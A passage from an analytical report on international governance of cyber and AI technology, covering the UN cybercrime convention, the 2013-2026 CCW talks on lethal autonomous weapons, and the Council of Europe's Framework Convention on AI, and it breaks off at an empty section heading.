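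Russia helped to prepare the convention but never signed it, because it concluded that one article infringed its sovereignty. It then promoted a convention of its own. *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026), from the news site Meduza, traces how its name changed. A 2016 draft referred to "cybercrime", the 2017 version to "information crime", and a 2019 General Assembly resolution to the use of ICTs "for criminal purposes". Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 mainly covers offences such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse material.

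| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention against Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2001 | 2024 |
| In force | Since 2004 | No; 40 ratifications needed |
| Signatures and parties | 82 parties (June 2026) | 96 signatures, 3 ratifications (December 2026) |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| Russia | Never signed | Signed, not ratified |
| China | Not a party | Signed, not ratified |

The Budapest figure comes from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), and the UN figures come from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). Three states, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, have ratified the UN convention. The Russian government planned to send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations.

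A cybercrime treaty differs from the talks on state conduct mainly in whom it restrains. It requires governments to punish private offenders, most of whom they want to catch anyway, and places few limits on their own intelligence services and armed forces. Governments also need each other's help, because a thief in one country can rob a bank in another and leave the evidence in a third. Compliance is also easier to check, because a government that asks for evidence knows whether it has received an answer, while a government that suffers a covert attack may not know who was responsible. Pleil notes that attackers can hide behind criminals or plant clues that point to another state.

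Procedure also played a part, because the expert groups needed consensus, while the negotiators of the UN convention could adopt provisions by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. In 2024 Iran forced votes on several human-rights safeguards and lost. But three of the last four expert groups produced reports under the consensus rule, so procedure cannot be the whole explanation.

States agreed less about cybercrime than the existence of two treaties suggests. The UN convention allows them to adjust some definitions, and its first parties have done so in reservations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Azerbaijan will punish unauthorised access only if the intruder breaches security measures to obtain data or has some other dishonest or criminal intent. Qatar rejects three whole articles as contrary to Islamic law and its own legislation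 and values. These articles cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent.

The convention also provides for sharing electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. National law determines which acts qualify, so a government that imprisons people for criticising it can ask other governments for evidence against a critic, although they may refuse if they believe the request is politically motivated. States finished the treaty without resolving the dispute over content, and it has since resurfaced. In January 2027 they will consider whether to negotiate a further protocol, which Propp sees as another opening for Russia's efforts to control information. They have also yet to agree on rules of procedure for the parties' conference. Anjum and Abdalla (2026),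 in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that talks on the rules failed in January 2026, mainly over the role of civil society.

### Voluntary norms as a step toward law or a substitute for it

Supporters of the UN process can point to steadily growing agreement. Twenty states agreed on the norms in 2015, and every UN member endorsed them in 2021. Humanitarian law appeared in the 2021 report, after disagreement over it had helped to block the 2017 one. Governments are also beginning to explain how they think existing law applies to cyberspace, and these statements can contribute to customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states that have published a position. That is fewer than one in five UN members, thirteen years after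 the agreement that international law applies.

Critics think the norms have taken the place of law. *The UN GGE is dead*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations after the 2017 collapse, argued that rules must be binding and violations punished, and that the expert groups had achieved neither. Two cyberattacks lend this argument some support. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed on the norm protecting infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. Four days after the 2017 group broke up, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage. The United States blamed Russian military intelligence for both attacks, and Russia denied involvement.

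These attacks show that the norms did not restrain everyone, but a treaty might not have done so either. It is also unclear what treaty the norms could have replaced. Russia has proposed a UN convention on international information security, while Western governments mostly maintain that existing law is sufficient and distrust any text that might legitimise censorship. Without the norms, there would probably have been no agreement at all. The critics have a stronger case about the present, because governments that do not want a treaty can cite the norms, and neither of the Global Mechanism's two thematic groups is devoted to international law. The Mechanism's members can discuss whether new binding obligations are needed, but they have no mandate to negotiate them.

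## Expert talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Diplomats have spent longer on autonomous weapons than on any other security risk of AI. They have met since 2014 under the CCW, the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 they tried to write the contents of an agreement before deciding whether it would be a treaty, so these talks are a more direct test of the claim about definitions than any of the older cases. On 4 September 2026 they agreed on a description of the weapons, but on 21 November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

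### From expert meetings to guiding principles

In April 2013 a coalition of campaign groups, now called Stop Killer Robots, began calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. That year the CCW's members asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Roboticists, lawyers and military officers spoke alongside diplomats. They disagreed on many points, including whether a machine might one day follow the law of war better than a frightened soldier, so they were not an epistemic community in Haas's sense. In 2016 the members set up a group of governmental experts open to every member, and diplomats and government lawyers took over most of the work.

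For years the group could not agree on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's broad definition covered any weapon able to choose and attack targets by itself. A Chinese position paper of 2018 used a much narrower one. It listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, that it kills indiscriminately, and that it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would have placed almost no limits on China.

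In 2019 the group avoided the problem by adopting eleven guiding principles that did not require a definition. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should also check whether new weapons are lawful and consider the risk that hackers or terrorists will get hold of them. The principles are voluntary and add little to existing law, which is probably why opponents of a treaty could accept them.

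Many states wanted to go further at the review conference of December 2021. The United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel were among those opposed, and under the consensus rule any one of them could have blocked the plan (Kahn, 2021, *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*). Two years later the CCW's members compromised by telling the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). This finally gave supporters a text to draft, while letting opponents take part without conceding that there should be a treaty.

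The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years, plus many informal meetings. Delegates spent much of this time on single words. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (Varella, 2025) describes how the chair rewrote the description of the weapons during the September 2025 session and delegates discussed the new version that Thursday.

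### The working description

The final version uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for one or more weapons and other technical parts "operating together", if the whole is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" (attacking it) with fatal results while no human operator intervenes. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) analyses this version.

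The most important word in the description is "capable". Some delegations wanted the description to depend instead on what a system is designed for, or on its primary function. According to the United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, In den Bosch stated for the record that the group had considered these proposals and not adopted them. The laser protocol of 1995, by contrast, defined a weapon by its purpose. Defining autonomous weapons that way would have left a large gap, because a government could say that its drone is designed to destroy radars, even if the explosion usually kills the crew.

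The word "lethal" narrows the definition less than one might expect. This matters because the law of war also protects people from unnecessary injury and civilian property from attack, and a treaty limited to deadly weapons could leave much of that out. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the word only in the weapon's name and noted that a system was still covered if someone could use it without killing anyone. The final version requires loss of life, but the chair explained that "capable of" applies to this phrase too, so the definition excludes only systems that cannot kill.

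The three verbs exclude more because they are joined by "and", so the description covers only systems that can do all three things by themselves. Armies already use software that picks out possible targets and passes them to an officer for approval. The description excludes this software as long as a human decides on each strike, even if the officer has only a few seconds and almost always agrees.

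A human can also make part of the choice in advance. The text distinguishes between a category of targets, such as tanks, and a specific group that the operators have picked, such as one formation. The chair explained that the text covers a system that selects its own targets within a category. By implication, it does not cover one that attacks only the group its operators picked.

| Wording | Brings in | Leaves out |
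|---|---|---|
| "Capable of" | An air-defence battery that a crew normally controls but that can also fire by itself | A gun with no automatic mode |
| Loss of life | A radar-hunting drone whose explosion can kill the crew | A machine that can only jam electronics |
| "Identifying, selecting, and engaging" | A drone that searches for tanks and attacks those it finds | Software that suggests targets to an officer who decides on each strike |
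| Category or specific group | A drone sent against any tank in an area | A drone sent against one formation that an officer picked out |
| "Operating together" | A weapon that takes data from whichever sensor in a network is best placed | A sensor with no link to the weapon |

The last row is in dispute. The December draft referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. In the EJIL: Talk! article, the lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of a weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, though the battery can fire without it. The chair said that "operating together" means much the same as the older phrase. Sari doubts this, because in a modern network the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance exactly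 what the weapon consists of, and a state might have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon.

The group had even more trouble with human control. Few delegations openly argue against it. Russia calls it important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The ICRC asks for "meaningful human control", a standard that a weapon could fail to meet. The United States prefers "human judgment" in its policy. Suppose an officer sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour and destroy any tank it finds. The officer has exercised judgement by choosing the place, the time and the type of target, but it is unclear whether anyone controls the drone during that hour, especially if the enemy is jamming its radio link.

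The delegates agreed on the words of the final text, but they did not all mean the same thing by them. The December draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When American and Turkish delegates described the final text, they used the phrase "control and human judgment", which, read strictly, does not require the control to be human. Turkey added for the record that neither term created a standard beyond existing law or required constant direct control by a human.

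### How the September 2026 report was weakened

On the last day of the talks, Reuters quoted diplomats who feared that the United States and Russia would prevent a report (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Both countries accepted the report in the end, after large cuts.

The fullest account comes from the Washington Post, which spoke to three people familiar with the talks and saw documents. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised it for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The group met behind closed doors on the final day, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations could not keep up with the changes. The two countries had several safeguards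 deleted:

- a requirement that the systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- a requirement to take ethical considerations into account when using them
- human review, before a strike, of the targets that an AI system has identified

The last of these, if it meant strictly that a human must review every target, would have come close to banning autonomous use of the weapons, which by definition can attack without human intervention. States that want to use them that way had a reason to object. An objection to predictability is harder to explain. According to the Post, the Pentagon's own 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some that the American delegation had removed. President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June, and the new version had not appeared by late September, so the negotiators may have been avoiding commitments that their government was about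 to drop.

Other governments confirmed parts of this account the following week at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of the passages on ethics and on how to apply human control in practice. France listed other omissions, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. The December draft had contained such a limit, to stop a weapon from learning to act outside its instructions.

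The American delegate described the same report as a collective success, and much of the draft survived. The report affirms that the law of war applies, requires control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with that law, and includes measures to reduce risks and hold people responsible. These provisions are not binding. Turkey joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations, and said that the group's work should not become a step towards a treaty.

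### Positions before the November conference

Most governments wanted to negotiate. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to start negotiations from the group's text, 66 of them CCW members. On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a strict mandate. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

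Also in October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly. Supporting such a resolution does not commit a state to a treaty. In the previous year's resolution, for example, the General Assembly called on the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" but set no date for those negotiations.

The ICRC wanted a treaty to include more than the September report did. ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the others to military objectives "by nature". These are things like tanks and warships that are always military, unlike a bridge or a house that becomes a target because of how an army is using it.

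Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law was sufficient and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It also expected the weapons to have big advantages, including helping compliance with the law of war. The United States praised the September report but asked for more time, probably several years, to work out how existing rules apply. It favoured voluntary measures, such as exchanging information about national practice. Before the conference opened, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that both countries were set to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

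China's brief statement supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate that everyone could accept, but neither asked for a treaty nor ruled one out. European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to a group of seven states that wanted a treaty within a year. France was willing to negotiate and to compromise, and Switzerland wanted a treaty that could include some non-binding parts. Britain did not sign the Irish statement.

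### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By midweek, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

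*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to this proposal over the next few days.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
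| Friday night | A plain "protocol"; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework convention. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. The majority gave up the binding protocol during the night, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were removed. The conference adopted the resulting text shortly before five in the morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

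The group of governmental experts now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The decision will again require consensus.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later there was one. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the experts on autonomous weapons do not know whether their text will be binding. A state that dislikes the draft can therefore wait until the end and then refuse to make it binding.

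The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, and the UN's disarmament chief was also hopeful. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, which emphasised that states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons. These officials have a point, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while this one covers the instrument itself and does not rule out a treaty. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one.

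### Definitions, the consensus rule and military interest

There is little sign that agreement on a description made the opponents more willing to negotiate, which suggests that unsettled definitions were not the main obstacle. The American delegate told the preparatory meeting that such a description had "long eluded us" and praised the new one as flexible and clear. Two months later, the United States still opposed a treaty mandate. Russia welcomed the report but rejected new restrictions in the same speech.

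However, states may have accepted the description so easily because it imposed no obligations and they remained free to change it later. A country with many air-defence batteries that can fire automatically has little reason to fight over the word "capable" in a non-binding report, but it would have a strong reason if that word decided which batteries a treaty restricted. The old arguments may therefore return when the group starts drafting. In that case, states will agree on what the weapons are while negotiating what to do about them, rather than beforehand.

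The consensus rule clearly mattered. If nearly all of the 98 states were among the CCW's 128 members, as 66 of the roughly 70 were in August, they made up about three quarters of the membership, enough under a two-thirds rule like the one for the UN cybercrime convention. But consensus was also required in 1995, when the United States dropped its opposition to a ban on blinding lasers, so the requirement does not explain why Russia and the United States maintained their opposition this time.

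Military interest is a better explanation. American officers had seen little use for a laser that blinds people, but armies want autonomous weapons because they are fast and put fewer soldiers at risk, as the Austrian diplomat Kmentt acknowledged in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) while arguing for regulation. Some armies are already using them. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers without a human choosing the targets, probably the first deaths of this kind. Jamming often cuts the link between drones and their pilots in that war, so a weapon that can finish an attack alone is very valuable.

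This explanation is also incomplete, because France and Germany have large arms industries too, yet both joined the call for a negotiating mandate. They may care more about legal restraints, or they may have found it easy to support a treaty they expected others to block. On balance, military interest best explains why Russia and the United States objected, and the consensus rule explains why their objections were enough to block a mandate. Definitions mattered less in 2026 than in 2018, when states did not agree on what kind of weapon they were discussing.

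### Negotiating outside the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states have done for other weapons. After the convention's members failed to ban anti-personnel landmines in the mid-1990s, Canada invited willing states to write their own treaty, and they finished it in 1997. Norway led a similar process on cluster munitions that produced a treaty in 2008. Løvold argues that states serious about AI weapons must now take this path. They would not need Russian or American consent, and could restore the safeguards dropped from the September report.

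The General Assembly is another possible forum, since it can open negotiations by a vote and includes states outside the CCW. It has held consultations on the subject. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* is In den Bosch's briefing to one of these meetings on the work in Geneva, with a welcome to states that were new to that work.

The disadvantage of negotiating outside the CCW is that the most important military powers would probably stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that countries find it hard to give up a useful weapon when a hostile neighbour keeps it. Even some supporters of a treaty are wary of leaving the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned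 against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen divisions between states.

### Voluntary commitments on military AI

Governments have also tried to agree on voluntary norms for military AI in general, which includes intelligence analysis and planning as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a short call to action. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. Neither the United States nor China signed.

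The United States presented its own political declaration at the first summit. In November 2023, other governments began endorsing a revised version without the original sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Nearly 60 states had joined by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. Under the declaration, armed forces should test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

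American policy has since moved away from such commitments. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from a Canadian think tank, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's call for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" and says that the United States and China are both abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. Both countries refused to sign the non-binding document in A Coruña, which suggests that legal obligation is not their only objection.

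## The Council of Europe's binding convention on AI

On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union (EU), and it also produced the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Its AI convention covers dangers to people's rights and to democracy but leaves out most dangers to international peace. The case can therefore show whether experts can lay the groundwork for an AI treaty, but not whether they can do so for a treaty on security.

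### The feasibility study, 2019 to 2021

Work on the convention began in September 2019, when the Council's member governments set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to study whether a treaty was feasible. Representatives of the member states made the committee's decisions, but other governments, international organisations, academics, companies and civil society groups could speak and join working groups (Hoxtell, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, 2025). In 2020 the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members are national legislators, recommended "a legally binding instrument governing artificial intelligence", according to *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer from the Alan Turing Institute.

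That December, CAHAI published a feasibility study in which it considered updating the Council's existing treaties or adopting a non-binding text, but recommended a new framework convention. A public consultation in 2021 drew 260 responses. Most respondents favoured a binding treaty, but they differed on whether it should regulate companies directly and how strict its monitoring should be.

In its final report of December 2021, CAHAI proposed a treaty that would apply to both public bodies and companies, sort AI systems into categories such as "low risk" and "unacceptable risk", and guarantee human oversight, according to De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy*. Government representatives had too large a role for CAHAI to be an epistemic community in Haas's sense. But its members had agreed on both the main dangers and the kind of instrument they wanted, which most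 of the UN's cyber groups failed to do.

### Who negotiated and who had to leave the room

A second committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in January 2022, and in June the ministers instructed it to negotiate a binding treaty. This settled from the start whether the treaty would be binding, a question that still divides states in the talks on autonomous weapons. Eleven non-members joined the 46 member states and the EU in the negotiations: the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel, the Holy See and five Latin American countries (Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay). China, India and Russia did not take part. The Council had expelled Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

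According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the companies that sent representatives. Hoxtell found that companies said little because they realised early that the treaty would not regulate them directly. Hoxtell also found that their attendance fell sharply after a draft came out in July 2023.

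Civil society groups had taken part in every CAHAI meeting, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). The new committee gave the drafting to a group that only potential parties to the convention could join. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the United States had asked for this to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv also reported that the Council's secretariat recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if the committee had adopted it. When observers protested in January 2023, the committee declined to reopen the matter.

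Officials defended the closed group by saying that it would work faster and that positions had been leaking. Outside groups could still attend plenary meetings and comment on drafts, but De Capitani expected them to have less than a day to read the revised text before the last plenary in March 2024. Hoxtell still credits these groups with the treaty's requirement to assess AI's impact on rights.

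The EU also slowed the talks because its own AI Act was still under negotiation and the European Commission did not want the treaty to conflict with it. The Commission received its negotiating mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began the following spring. The committee finished about a year later, and the Council of Europe's ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

### A definition borrowed from the OECD

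The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich democracies, published principles for AI in 2019 and adopted a revised definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. The Council of Europe's draft convention of 18 December used the same wording, which became Article 2.

Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Suppose a town uses a program to reject claims for housing benefit. The program is ordinary software if it only applies rules that officials wrote, such as rejecting everyone above a certain income, but it is an AI system if it worked out from thousands of past decisions which claims to reject. It remains an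 AI system even if it stops learning once the town starts using it, because the definition allows for systems that vary in how much they adapt after deployment.

Borrowing this text spared the negotiators an argument that was already under way. In ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023), civil society groups had asked for a broad definition, while companies wanted a narrow one in line with the OECD's. Many of the negotiating governments had just accepted the new wording at the OECD. Another reason for the choice, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, is that shared terms make it easier for a state to apply several AI agreements consistently in its own law. The drafters could also refer to an existing OECD memorandum for details. Nobody has measured how much time this saved, but the weapons talks took more than a decade to agree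 on a description.

The definition was also easy to accept because little depended on it. States have duties regarding a system that meets it only if the system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and they have wide discretion in carrying out those duties. The explanatory report adds that the definition is meant only for this treaty and not as a universal one. The UN scientific panel has a harder task in defining AI, and its definition has drawn criticism.

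The negotiators agreed on a definition of the technology in Article 2 but left several of the harms they wanted to prevent undefined. The convention never defines "risk", and it protects "democratic institutions and processes", a term that, according to the explanatory report, has no commonly agreed definition.

### What parties must do

The convention requires parties to "adopt or maintain" measures that make the use of AI consistent with human rights they already recognise, so a state with adequate laws may not need new ones. It creates no new human rights. Chapter III lists seven principles, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.

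Article 16 sets out how parties must deal with risk. For example, if a welfare agency wants a model that flags possible fraud, the state's rules should make someone consider the model's purpose, how likely it is to flag innocent people, and how badly that would hurt them. Where appropriate, the assessors should hear from claimants and test the model before it is used. They must record their findings, act on them, watch for harm once the model is running, and repeat the process over the system's life. A claimant who loses benefits must be able to get enough information to challenge the decision and must have somewhere to complain.

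The explanatory report describes the purpose of Article 16 as a "uniform approach" to risk, but also leaves much to each state.

| Duty | What each party decides |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life | The method, and which categories of system need a detailed assessment |
| Consider banning or suspending uses incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Which uses are incompatible, and whether to ban them or do something else |
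| Let people contest decisions that AI made or "substantially informed" | What "substantially informed" means |
| Seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine | When such a notice is appropriate |
| Provide independent oversight | Which body or bodies do it |

After assessing the same fraud model, one party could therefore ban it and another could use it nationwide without either necessarily breaking the treaty. To make assessments more consistent, the Council and the Alan Turing Institute developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method that the Council published in November 2024.

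Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, parties must report on their measures to a Conference of the Parties. The conference can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties. Courts may matter more, since national courts and the European Court of Human Rights could draw on the convention when they apply existing rights to AI.

### National security, defence and private companies

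Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention, in wording the drafters took from the Council's founding statute. It makes coverage of national security optional. A party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. The convention still covers ordinary police work, as well as systems with both civilian and security uses when someone uses them for civilian purposes.

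According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. American officials reasoned that a government such as China's could then join only by accepting limits on its security services. But EU governments had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. De Capitani, writing before the talks ended, reported that the Americans opposed covering national security. Hoxtell's later account draws on interviews and is probably more reliable, although participants may describe their own positions too favorably in hindsight.

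The sharpest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, because Congress had passed no general law on AI that would let the administration promise more. Britain, Canada and Japan supported this position. The EU wanted the treaty to cover all companies unless a state opted out.

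Under the compromise, every party must address the risks that private companies create, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the explanatory report. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the convention's rules, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Hoxtell calls the result an exemption for most private activity, which is slightly too strong, because a party that did nothing about companies would be in breach.

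Applied to dangers like those in UNIDIR's taxonomy, the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature has these effects:

| Danger | Position under the convention |
|---|---|
| An air-defence system mistakes glare for a missile | Outside, as national defence |
| An intelligence service relies on a flawed AI summary in a crisis | A party may leave it out, as national security |
| Researchers lose control of an unreleased model during a test | Outside, unless the test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
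| A company's public model helps someone design a poison | Inside if it threatens human rights, but each party chooses its measures |
| A hacker corrupts the training data of a welfare agency's model | Inside |

The first two rows contain the dangers most likely to start a war. Loss of control is a less clear case, because a test dangerous enough to threaten people's right to life would bring the research back within the convention's scope. But the convention does not say who should judge, before a test, whether it is that dangerous.

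### Signatures and ratifications

In late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Fifteen were members of the Council, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others were Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU, which signed on behalf of its 27 members.

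Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from Council members. None of the EU's own members has signed separately. The convention enters into force just over three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four governments ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect until April 2027. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

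### How much the expert work explains

The treaty took its subject from CAHAI's study, and governments followed the study's advice to write a framework convention. They followed its proposals on content much less closely. The final text has no risk categories and no explicit guarantee of human oversight, and it lets states treat companies differently from public bodies.

The treaty also required few concessions from the governments that negotiated it. EU members would be subject to the stricter AI Act anyway, and the American position followed rules that already applied to federal agencies. The treaty also built on human rights law that all the governments had already accepted. The case is therefore good evidence that expert work can lead to a binding text on AI, but only among governments that already agreed on a good deal and did not have to give up much. The hardest disputes were about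 which activities the treaty would cover, and a better definition of AI would not have resolved them.

### Weak treaty or base for protocols

De Capitani warned in early 2024 that the convention might become an "empty shell". The committee's first draft contained an article on prohibited practices and separate rules for systems that posed significant or unacceptable risks. Later drafts dropped these and softened some duties, so that states would only have to "seek to ensure" a result. In January 2024, ECNL's *Open letter to COE AI Convention negotiators* (2024) asked governments to cover companies and public bodies equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security. The negotiators did neither. After they finished, Karine Caunes of CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the talks, said it was "still an open question" whether the committee had fulfilled its purpose.

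Marc Rotenberg, who founded the same group and had co-written the 2023 protest against closed drafting, viewed the convention more favourably once the text was complete. In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), he emphasises that parties must consider bans, provide legal remedies and set up independent oversight. He also compares the convention with the Council's earlier treaties on cybercrime and data protection, both of which gained parties outside Europe. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, argued that a treaty on AI had to be flexible enough for countries with different legal systems to accept.

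Defenders can also point to the preamble, which says that "further instruments" may supplement the convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites the convention as an example of a framework convention, like the one that preceded the Montreal Protocol. But the paper also reports advice from the researchers Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos that a framework convention on AI should list its future protocols and set dates for negotiating them, and the Council's convention does neither.

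The convention will also be harder to strengthen than the Montreal Protocol. A qualified majority can tighten the Montreal Protocol's limits, while an amendment to the AI convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. An additional protocol that bound only the states that joined it would be easier to achieve, and could in principle set stricter rules for companies that develop the most powerful models. A protocol on military AI would have to be negotiated elsewhere, because the Council's statute excludes national defence from its work.

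## Expert dialogues that write definitions of AI risks

The Council of Europe's negotiators borrowed a definition of AI but left several of AI's dangers undefined, and China took no part in their work. American and Chinese experts have tried to define the dangers in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing started it in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, as Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though there is little evidence that the experts' dialogue led to the agreement.

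### From one manual to two glossaries

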